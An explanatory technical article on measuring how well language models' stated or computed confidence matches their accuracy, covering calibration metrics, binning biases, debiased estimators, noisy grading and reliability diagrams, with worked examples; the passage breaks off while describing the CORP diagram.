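# Measuring AI calibration when correctness labels are noisy

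## What does it mean for an AI's confidence to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. The idea has long been used in weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. When a language model answers a question, the forecast is the probability that its own answer is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example: out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. That paper prompted much further work, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) counts 82 major metrics. Calibration is useful in practice because it lets a system pass the answers it is least confident in to a human expert, as *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian,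 Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Checking calibration requires a confidence and a correctness label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for every answer. Combining them is simple arithmetic. Most of the difficulty is in obtaining them, especially the labels for free-text answers, because the person or program grading those answers sometimes makes mistakes.

### The definition

Write $Z$ for the confidence and $Y$ for true correctness, so that $Y = 1$ if the answer is in fact correct and $Y = 0$ if it is not. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if

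$$E[Y \mid Z] = Z.$$

An AI's confidence is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $z$, the share that are correct is $z$. For example, ten answers at 0.7 are perfectly calibrated if seven of them are right. The definition only makes sense for groups of answers, because a single answer at 0.7 is either right, which makes the confidence 0.3 too low, or wrong, which makes it 0.7 too high.

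The true calibration error is the average distance from this ideal over the whole population of answers:

$$\text{True calibration error} = E\big[\,\lvert E[Y \mid Z] - Z \rvert\,\big].$$

According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), two things determine a model's calibration error: the calibration curve, which gives its actual accuracy at each level of confidence, and the distribution of its confidences. A model could therefore have the same curve on two sets of questions but a larger error on one, because more of its answers there have confidence levels that are far from the actual accuracy.

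### Where the confidence comes from

A language model's answer has no single natural confidence, so researchers have to construct one. The simplest way is to ask the model. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They prompted models for a best guess and a confidence as a percentage. Models can also express confidence in words. Tian and colleagues let models choose among phrases from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", then converted each phrase to a number using a survey of 123 people.

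Confidence can also be computed from token probabilities. As a model writes, it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which does not depend on length. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) describes a variant called P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "True" relative to "False" as the confidence.

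Researchers without access to token probabilities can instead estimate confidence from agreement among repeated samples. Wei and colleagues put each question to a model 100 times and used the frequency of the most common answer as the confidence in it. Measuring agreement requires a rule for when two answers count as the same. Wei and colleagues matched strings, Tian and colleagues had a language model judge equivalence, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups samples by meaning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines sampling with stated confidence by averaging the confidences stated in all the samples that agree on the majority answer.

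Calibration, then, belongs to a model together with a method of extracting confidence. "GPT-4 is well calibrated" is an incomplete sentence.

### Expected calibration error, by hand

Nobody can compute the true calibration error directly, because of the inner term $E[Y \mid Z]$. A test set may hold one answer at confidence 0.83 and none at 0.84, which is no basis for estimating the accuracy at either value. The usual way round this is to pool answers with similar confidence into $M$ bins. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ answers, with mean confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and observed accuracy $\text{acc}_m$, the expected calibration error is

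$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert .$$

Equal-width bins cover equal ranges of confidence, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, while equal-mass bins hold equal numbers of answers. Both are common. In one paper, Wei and colleagues used 15 equal-width bins for stated confidence and 30 equal-mass bins for answer frequency.

The literature uses the term "ECE" (expected calibration error) inconsistently. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, use "ECE" for the population quantity and "Binning ECE" for the estimate, while *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses "ECE" for the binned estimate and calls the quantity being estimated the true calibration error. Separate names are useful because many problems in measuring calibration come from differences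 between the estimate and its target.

Here are ten invented answers in three equal-width bins, with the correctness label in brackets after each confidence.

| Bin | Confidence (label) | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.20 (0), 0.30 (1) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.40 (0), 0.45 (1), 0.55 (0), 0.60 (1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
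| 2/3 to 1 | 0.85 (1), 0.88 (0), 0.92 (1), 0.95 (1) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

Weighting each gap by its share of answers gives 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.11. On average, confidence and accuracy differ by 11 percentage points.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. In the example, the point at (0.25, 0.50) lies above the diagonal, which means the model was underconfident, or right more often than its confidence implied. The point at (0.50, 0.50) lies on the diagonal, and the one at (0.90, 0.75) lies below it, which means the model was overconfident. Many papers draw bars over each bin, but Lane recommends placing markers at each bin's mean confidence, because a marker at the bin's centre misleads when the answers cluster to one side. Guo and colleagues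 warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, and in the example the largest gap is in a bin with only two answers.

Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. ECE was 0.140 when confidence came from the frequency of sampled answers, 0.164 when it came from asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.068 when the model stated a probability along with its answer. Their definition includes the phrase "average (squared) error", so the scale may not match the formula above exactly. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that the points for stated confidence were well below the diagonal for every model they plotted. For one of those models, o1-preview, answer frequency roughly matched accuracy.

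### Squared measures and ranking

RMS calibration error squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2}\,.$$

Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight. In the example, the result is √(0.2 × 0.0625 + 0.4 × 0.0225), or about 0.147, compared with an ECE of 0.11. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) estimates this measure with bins of 100 predictions each. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) calls the population version of this squared measure "the calibration error", so two papers that report a calibration error may be reporting different quantities.

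The Brier score, which meteorologists developed for judging forecasts, does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $z_i$ and its label $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (z_i - y_i)^2 .$$

The Brier score for the ten answers is 0.226. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises the expected score by reporting an honest probability. It also measures more than calibration. Over the whole population, it equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus the average of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the real accuracy at each level of confidence. This second term is positive unless confidence completely separates right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives random guessing on four-choice questions as a reference point. With a stated confidence of 25%, guessing is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of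 0.1875. This is lower than the score for the ten answers, even though the guesser's confidence gives no information about which answers are right, so Brier scores from question sets of different difficulty are hard to compare.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is purely about ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

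$$\text{AUROC} = P(Z_i > Z_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(Z_i = Z_j \mid Y_i = 1, Y_j = 0).$$

The example has six correct answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 17 of these pairs, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. An AUROC of 1 means that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance.

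### Calibration is not discrimination

A model's confidence can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding which answers to trust. If a model ignores the question and attaches its average accuracy to every answer, each of the ten answers above gets a confidence of 0.60. Sixty per cent of them are correct, so the calibration error is zero, but every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every image in a set of half dogs and half cats, and write that it is calibrated "but not very useful". The Brier score of the constant 0.60 confidence is 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.226 of the original, miscalibrated confidences, because those carry some information about which answers are right.

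Conversely, a model can have a perfect AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.51 and every wrong answer 0.50, its AUROC is 1, but its true calibration error is about 0.49. Any transformation that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged but can improve or worsen calibration.

Ranking and calibration measures can also diverge in real measurements. Kim and Kang tested five open models on four question-answering datasets, keeping each answer and its label fixed and changing only the text placed before the answer when they measured its token probabilities. Replacing a bare question with the prompt that had produced the answer raised average AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757, but average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308. Meanwhile, mean confidence rose from 0.149, mostly below accuracy, to 0.732, above accuracy in all 20 combinations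 of model and dataset, so the models went from mostly underconfident to overconfident with almost no change in average ECE. Kim and Kang recommend reporting a ranking measure alongside ECE, and there seems to be no good argument against doing so.

### Who decides whether an answer is correct

Every measure so far assumes that the correctness labels are right. That is mostly reasonable for multiple-choice questions, where a program compares the letter the model picks with the answer key. Free-form answers are harder to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. For example, SimpleQA has a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. A grader that requires an exact match would reject the correct answer "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game". A grader that only checks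 whether the answer contains the name would accept it, but would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst", which is wrong under SimpleQA's rules. SimpleQA is still an easy case, because its writers made sure each question had a single short answer.

In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) surveyed 67 papers published from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in language generation, and recorded the grader or graders each used to decide correctness.

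| Grader | How it assigns the label | Papers (of 67) |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | A model compares the answer with the reference and returns a verdict | 26 |
| Word overlap | The answer passes if it shares enough words with the reference (ROUGE-L, for example) | 19 |
| Exact or fuzzy match | The answer must equal, or nearly equal, the reference string | 14 |
| Semantic similarity | The answer passes if its numerical representation is close enough to the reference's | 11 |
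| Human labelling | A person reads the answer and decides | 6 |
| Unidentifiable | The paper does not make the method clear | 7 |

Overlap and similarity measures produce a score, so evaluators must choose a cut-off to convert it to 0 or 1. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the cut-offs used in earlier work. The usual choice for ROUGE-L was 0.5, though some papers tried a range of values from 0.1 to 1.0, and one paper used 0.9 for a similarity measure. Evaluators must also decide how to grade refusals. SimpleQA grades them separately as "not attempted". *ConfidenceBench* replaces them with a random choice at 25% confidence, on the grounds that dropping them would make models that refuse most often on hard questions look better.

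A grader can make a strict error, labelling a correct answer wrong, or a lenient error, labelling a wrong answer correct. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Their sum minus one, written $J$, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Few researchers know these numbers for their own grader. Of the 61 papers in the survey that used an automated grader, 14 checked it against human judgement.

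A correctly computed calibration figure can still be misleading for three reasons. First, answers with different confidences share a bin, so overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel. Putting all ten example answers in a single bin lowers ECE from 0.11 to 0.01. Second, each bin holds few answers, so its accuracy depends partly on chance. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that ECE is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Third, some labels are wrong. If the correct answer with confidence 0.95 were marked incorrect, the example's ECE would rise to 0.21.

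## How do bins and small samples bias the measured calibration error?

Even if every correctness label is right, ECE can be lower than the true calibration error because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within wide bins. It can also be higher because of random variation in bins with few samples. Adding bins reduces the first bias but increases the second.

### Wide bins hide error

Binning can hide calibration error when a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident answers. For example, half the answers in a bin might have confidence 0.6 and be right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.8 and are right 60% of the time. Every confidence is 20 percentage points away from the accuracy, so the true calibration error is 0.2. But the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.7, so it shows a gap of zero. A larger test set wouldn't help, because the errors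 in the two halves would still cancel.

A bin's signed gap is the weighted average of the signed gaps of the smaller bins it could be split into, and the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Splitting a bin can therefore raise ECE but never lower it. Kumar and colleagues likewise prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error is at most the true error. For any fixed set of bins, they also construct a case in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. This can happen when a model's confidences all lie very close to 0.5, and the model is always right at some of those values and always wrong at the values in between.

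Kumar and colleagues tested for this kind of hidden error in a real model, VGG16, which classifies ImageNet photographs with 64.3% accuracy. They recalibrated it with Platt scaling, which passes confidences through a fitted S-shaped curve, and measured its RMS calibration error on 25,000 held-out images using different numbers of equal-mass bins. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They found similar results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

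### Small bins create error

Now take a perfectly calibrated bin. It holds $n_m$ answers, each with confidence $p$ and each right with probability $p$. The observed accuracy will rarely equal $p$ exactly. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n_m}$, and the average absolute deviation of a roughly normal quantity is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.8) times its standard deviation, so

$$E\,\lvert \text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m \rvert \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi n_m}}.$$

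With accuracy near 0.8, that is about 7 percentage points for 20 answers per bin and about 3 points for 100. Some bins will be too high and others too low, but the absolute value discards the signs, so the deviations add up across bins. The same normal approximation gives the average measured gap when the bin really is miscalibrated:

| True gap (points) | Average measured gap, 20 answers | Average measured gap, 100 answers |
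|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 11.2 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 20.0 |

The inflation is largest for a calibrated model and almost disappears once the true gap is much bigger than the noise, because chance then rarely flips the sign of the measured gap. Small bins also make models harder to tell apart. With 20 answers per bin, the measured error of a model that is off by 5 points is only about 1 point higher than that of a perfectly calibrated model.

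For squared gaps, the average excess in a bin of $n_m$ answers is $p(1-p)/n_m$. Weighting by the bin's share of the $n$ answers makes this $p(1-p)/n$, which doesn't depend on how many answers the bin holds. Every occupied bin therefore adds about the same amount of noise, so doubling the number of bins doubles the excess in the squared error.

This complicates the ImageNet result. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.15, a perfectly calibrated classifier tested on 25,000 images would have an uncorrected RMS error of about 0.01 with 15 bins and about 0.025 with 100. So when the uncorrected error rises with the number of bins, part of the increase is calibration error that the coarser bins hid, and part is sampling noise.

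Futami and Fujisawa combine the two biases in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. On average, ECE is at least as large as the binned error, which is at most as large as the true error. Average ECE is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error, and we can't tell from a single ECE figure which bias is larger.

### Checking estimates against a known answer

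Nobody knows the true calibration error on real data, so it is hard to say how biased an estimate is. Roelofs and colleagues, in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, therefore used simulation. They chose a distribution of confidences and a calibration curve, which together determine the true error. They generated each artificial test set by drawing confidences from the distribution and labelling each answer correct with the probability the curve gives for its confidence. They calculated the bias as the average estimate over 1,000 such test sets minus the true error.

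For realism, the simulation uses distributions and curves fitted to the outputs of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Its version of ECE squares the gaps, so it is the RMS calibration error from the previous section.

The bias grew as the true error shrank, so it was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which could appear to be off by 2% even with 5,000 answers. The noise formula gives a similar figure. If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $p(1-p)$ averages 1/6, and with 15 bins the expected RMS error is roughly $\sqrt{15 \times \tfrac{1}{6} / 5000}$, or 0.022. With 200 answers it is 0.11. At that sample size, Roelofs and colleagues found that a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

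Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried. The difference was clearest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where most confidences were close to 1. Equal-width bins put nearly all of those answers in the top bin and only a few in each of the others. With squared gaps, the noise a bin adds depends on $p(1-p)$ and not on the bin's size, so a bin of three answers near 0.5 adds more noise than a bin of thousands near 0.98. This argument is weaker for ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, because small bins then add less noise than large ones. Roelofs and colleagues left absolute gaps to future work. Their result is good evidence for equal-mass bins when confidences are continuous and the measure is squared, and weaker evidence otherwise.

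They also proposed the monotonic sweep, a way to choose the number of bins. It assumes that a model's real accuracy doesn't fall as its confidence rises, so a dip in measured accuracy from one bin to the next is probably noise. The method starts with one equal-mass bin, adds bins one at a time, and stops at the last number before a dip appears.

In the ten-answer example from the previous section, two bins of five answers have accuracies of 0.40 and 0.80. Three bins, of 3, 3 and 4 answers, have accuracies that still rise, from 0.33 to 0.67 to 0.75. With four bins, of 2, 3, 2 and 3 answers, accuracy drops from 0.50 in the first bin to 0.33 in the second, so the sweep stops at three bins. ECE with those three bins is 0.11, which happens to match the equal-width result, while RMS calibration error is 0.121 instead of 0.147.

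Across the simulations based on real classifiers, the equal-mass sweep's average absolute bias was about 30% smaller than that of the best competing method, the debiased estimator described below. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator had the smaller bias. Four or fewer bins worked best for these models, and the sweep tended to choose too many.

These biases can lead researchers to pick the wrong recalibration method. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten classifiers: histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin), isotonic regression (which fits a rising step function) and temperature scaling (which divides the model's raw scores by a constant). They counted a choice as right if it agreed with an estimate of the true error from fitted curves. Choosing by plain ECE was right for 3 of the 10 classifiers,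 and choosing by the sweep was right for those 3 and 4 others. The fitted curves were all monotonic by construction, and the sweep also assumes monotonicity, so the comparison probably favours the sweep somewhat. Ten classifiers is also a small sample.

Another simulation measured how reliably the estimators detect any miscalibration at a 5% false alarm rate. Detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers, and with fewer than 500 answers, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected. Many question-answering test sets fall between those sizes, so a low measured error on one of them is weak evidence of good calibration.

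Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, tested the sweep on a different dataset, CIFAR-5m, which contains 5 million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10. They estimated the true calibration curves from a million held-out images and gave the estimators between 1,000 and 10,000 images. On average, a reliability diagram with 15 equal-mass bins was 0.0095 away from the true curve, compared with 0.0086 for the sweep. With 10,000 images, the sweep had no advantage (0.0068, against 0.0066 for 15 bins).

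Kängsepp and colleagues also tried choosing the number of bins by cross-validation. They fitted the diagram to part of the test set and kept the number of bins that best predicted the labels in the rest. This gave slightly better diagrams than the sweep (0.0085) but slightly worse estimates of the calibration error. All these classifiers had already been recalibrated, so the differences between methods were small in absolute terms. The sweep looks like a reasonable default, but the evidence for it is less decisive than the 7 out of 10 result suggests.

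### Subtracting the noise

Instead of choosing bins to limit the noise, one can estimate the noise and subtract it. For squared gaps this is easy, because the average excess in a bin is $p(1-p)/n_m$ and the observed accuracy provides an unbiased estimate of it. The debiased estimator of the squared calibration error is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right].$$

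Suppose a bin holds 20 answers at confidence 0.80, and 18 of them are right. Accuracy is 0.90, so the squared gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.01. The correction is 0.90 × 0.10 / 19, or 0.0047, which leaves 0.0053. The square root of that is about 0.07, so the correction reduces the gap from 10 points to about 7. If 17 were right instead, the squared gap would be 0.0025 and the correction 0.0067, so the bin's contribution would be negative.

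Negative contributions are necessary because they offset the bins in which chance made the gap too large. Rounding each one up to zero would bring back much of the bias. The total can also be negative, which means that the data contain no sign of miscalibration at this resolution.

The bias correction comes from weather forecasting. Kumar and colleagues credit Bröcker, and separately Ferro and Fricker, who in 2012 published corrections for the part of a forecast score that measures calibration. Kumar and colleagues added a proof that the debiased estimator needs less data. To get within 50% of the true squared calibration error of a model with $M$ possible confidence values, the uncorrected estimator needs a number of answers roughly proportional to $M$, while the debiased one needs a number roughly proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, the debiased estimates were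 much closer to the truth with 100 bins. With 10 bins the results were mixed, though the correction avoided the worst errors.

ECE itself uses absolute gaps, for which there is no such simple formula. Kumar and colleagues propose simulating the noise instead:

1. For each bin, draw a new accuracy from a normal distribution centred on the observed accuracy, with variance $\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)/n_m$.
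2. Compute ECE from the simulated accuracies, and average the result over many draws.
3. Treat the amount by which this average exceeds the original ECE as the bias, and subtract it from the original.

For the bin with 17 right answers out of 20, the measured gap is 0.05 and the simulated gap averages about 0.076. The estimated bias is the difference, 0.026, and subtracting it from the measured gap gives a corrected gap of 0.024.

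They tested this on ImageNet with 15 and 100 bins and got estimates much closer to the truth than plain ECE, but they call the method a heuristic and prove nothing about it. It also undercorrects when the model is calibrated, because the simulation starts from observed accuracies that already contain noise. Under the normal approximation, the correction leaves $2 - \sqrt{2}$, or about 59%, of the original bias when the model is perfectly calibrated. With 20 answers per bin and accuracy near 0.8, the false gap falls from about 7 points to about 4. The squared version is safer for supporting a claim that a model is almost perfectly calibrated.

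Neither correction recovers error hidden inside a bin. In the example with confidences of 0.6 and 0.8, the debiased estimate would be close to zero. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) analyses a related estimator and likewise finds that, for a miscalibrated model, the remaining bias shrinks only as the bins get finer. Debiasing helps in practice because it makes finer bins practical to use.

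### How many bins to use

Futami and Fujisawa derive a rule for choosing the number of bins by bounding each bias separately. If the calibration curve's slope never exceeds $L$, using $M$ equal-width bins underestimates the calibration error by at most $(1+L)/M$, and the average bias from a sample of size $n$ is at most $\sqrt{2M \ln 2 / n}$. Increasing $M$ lowers the first bound but raises the second, so their sum is smallest when $M$ is proportional to $n^{1/3}$. The sum then shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. Equal-mass bins give the same rates.

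Taken literally, the cube-root rule gives 10 bins for 1,000 answers, 16 for SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and 30 for 27,000. Eight times as much data allows only twice as many bins and halves the bias. However, the rule leaves out a constant. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 answers, the bound is smallest at about 23 bins, where it still allows a bias of 27 points. The rule is therefore useful for scaling the number of bins with the size of the test set, but not for choosing between 10 and 20.

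Language-model researchers choose bins in several ways. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses equal-mass bins and sets their number by Sturges' rule, $\log_2 n + 1$, rounded up. This gives 11 bins for its 1,000 questions, close to the cube root of 10. On larger test sets, Sturges' rule gives far fewer bins than the cube root, such as 16 rather than 30 for 27,000 answers. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the monotonic sweep throughout.

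The best number of bins also depends on what the measurement is for. In *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, Kipnis (2026) asks how many bins a test can use and still detect an error of a given size. The forecasts are of continuous quantities, and they are calibrated when outcomes fall evenly across the predicted distribution. In one example with 5,000 outcomes, the density of outcomes swings above and below the ideal 50 times across the range, and the true error is 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin covers one complete swing, so the highs and lows cancel and the measured error is zero. Kipnis's formula allows up to 303 bins if false alarms and misses together must stay below 10%, and 303 bins capture about 95% of the error.

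Setting the number of bins to the cube root of the sample size would give 17 bins here and miss almost all of the calibration error. Calibration curves for question answering probably don't oscillate this quickly, but a binned diagram wouldn't show it if they did. Reporting the error with two or three different numbers of bins takes almost no extra work and gives some protection.

### When many answers share the same confidence

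Language models that state their confidence as a percentage mostly use a few round numbers, whereas most of this theory assumes that confidences vary continuously. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, prompted six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions, and GPT-5.2 gave 95 on 42%. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight values on SST-2, a sentiment classification dataset, and that more than half of its confidences were exactly 95%.

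When many answers have the same confidence, ECE with equal-width bins is very sensitive to which bin includes a boundary value. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.90 confidence and gets 96 right, and gives another 100 at 1.00 and gets 97 right. If the top bin is "0.9 and above", it contains both groups, so mean confidence is 0.95, accuracy is 0.965, and ECE is 0.015. If the top bin is "above 0.9", the groups fall in separate bins with gaps of 0.06 and 0.03, and ECE is 0.045, three times as large. Few papers report which endpoint rule they use.

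Equal-mass bins have a different problem, because they have to split blocks of answers that share the same confidence. Splitting such a block reveals no miscalibration and only adds noise. If a calibrated model gives 400 answers at 0.95 confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points with one bin of 400, and about 1.7 with four bins of 100.

The result can be far worse if the software splits tied scores between bins by their order in the file. Take 200 answers at confidence 0.5, with the 100 correct ones listed first. The model is perfectly calibrated, but splitting the list into two equal bins gives accuracies of 1 and 0, and an ECE of 0.5. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) describes this fault in an evaluation of deepfake detectors. It appeared where detectors were weak, because recalibration had pushed their scores towards a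 single constant, and it created a false association between poor detection and poor calibration. Breaking ties at random removes the dependence on file order, but the extra noise from splitting remains.

A better option for stated confidence is one bin per stated value. All the answers in a bin then have the same confidence, so errors at different confidence levels cannot cancel, and the debiased squared estimator is used in the setting Kumar and colleagues analysed. Estimates for rare values are still noisy, and a value that appears only once has to be merged with a neighbouring one because the correction divides by $n_m - 1$. But the common values alone are often enough to judge a model's calibration. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 66.1% and was right on 83% of those. The standard error of that accuracy is about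 1.5 points, so sampling noise cannot explain the 17-point gap. This value contributes 0.11 to the ECE, which Dai and Wang report as 0.14 in total.

Ties in confidence can also distort measures that use no bins. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which tracks accuracy as a system rejects its least confident answers. Joining the curve's points with straight lines assumes that the system can sensibly order answers with tied confidence and reject only some of them, which it can't. Confidence based on agreement among four samples ranked first of the five with straight lines (0.808) and last with steps (0.683).

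Merdjanovska and colleagues also broke up the ties by averaging over the probabilities the model assigned to each digit of its stated percentage. On SST-2, this turned 8 distinct values into at least 630. Average ECE over their four datasets barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, so the ties didn't cause the miscalibration.

### Does the choice of bins change conclusions about language models?

The choice of bins changes the measured ECE. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang measured an ECE of 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. Ten equal-mass bins gave 0.051. LLaMA-4-Maverick ranged from 0.078 to 0.145 under the same four schemes. When they asked the models for a confidence from 0 to 20 instead, the difference between equal-width and equal-mass bins fell from more than 0.03 to less than 0.01 for both models.

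Rankings are usually more stable than the ECE values themselves. In Dai and Wang's tests on MMLU, the 0–20 scale had the lowest ECE and the 0–100 scale the highest at all three bin counts. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) recomputes ECE under five binning rules for a model called Laya. The ECE of the original confidences ranges from 0.133 to 0.156, but it is always higher than that of two recalibrated versions, which also stay in the same order. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) proposes a confidence method for language-model agents. Across five bin counts and both types of bin, the best version of the method has the lowest or tied-lowest error in every setting except one, where it trails by 0.01.

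This is only somewhat reassuring about large differences. In each case the researchers were checking their own conclusions. More importantly, every binning rule uses the same answers. A method that happened to do well on those questions will tend to do well under every rule, so agreement among rules can't rule out chance. Researchers need to resample the questions or test on new ones to do that.

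The number of bins can change how two confidence signals compare. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with an internal probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, on 842 questions. With 10 equal-width bins, their calibration errors are nearly equal, at 0.0326 for stated confidence and 0.0338 for the probe. With 15 bins, the errors are 0.0366 and 0.0500, which makes stated confidence look clearly better. But the probe's squared calibration error with 10 bins is 0.0022, and a perfectly calibrated signal with answers in all 10 bins would score about 0.0020 on 842 questions from noise alone, so the probe may be almost perfectly calibrated, but the test set is too small to tell.

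## Which reliability diagrams and bin-free measures are more dependable?

A reliability diagram is more dependable if it shows how much of its pattern could be due to chance, which the usual binned version doesn't. Statisticians have developed better diagrams and several measures that don't need bins. These differ mainly in what they assume about the calibration curve and in whether they tend to overstate or understate calibration error.

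### What a binned diagram leaves out

A binned diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents unless it comes with a histogram, and its shape depends on where the bin edges fall. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different diagrams. The 10-bin diagram had a sharp spike near 0.25, which they treat as an artefact of a sparsely filled bin.

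Error bars help separate real gaps from chance. A consistency bar shows the range of accuracies that a perfectly calibrated model would produce in a bin, so it sits around the diagonal. A confidence interval sits around the observed accuracy and shows which true accuracies are compatible with the data.

Consistency bars and confidence intervals can disagree about whether a model is calibrated. Suppose a bin holds 20 answers at confidence 0.80, and 12 of them are right. A calibrated model would get between 13 and 19 right about 96% of the time, so the consistency bar runs from 0.65 to 0.95. The observed accuracy of 0.60 falls outside it. The textbook 95% confidence interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.39 to 0.81, which includes 0.80. The consistency bar is the better guide to whether the model could be calibrated, because it uses the exact spread that calibration implies. The confidence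 interval is more useful for judging how far off the model might be.

The textbook interval is especially misleading when every answer in a bin is right, because its width is then zero. If 20 answers at confidence 0.95 are all correct, the interval seems to rule out an accuracy of 0.95, yet a calibrated model would get all 20 right 36% of the time. Even well-constructed error bars each apply to a single bin, so with ten bins and 90% bars, about one point will fall outside its bar by chance.

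### The CORP diagram

Dimitriadis and colleagues' own proposal, the CORP diagram, removes the choice of bins. It assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises, and finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the labels. This is the same isotonic regression that serves for recalibration, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it:

1. Sort the answers by confidence and take each label as a first estimate of accuracy, averaging the labels of answers with the same confidence.
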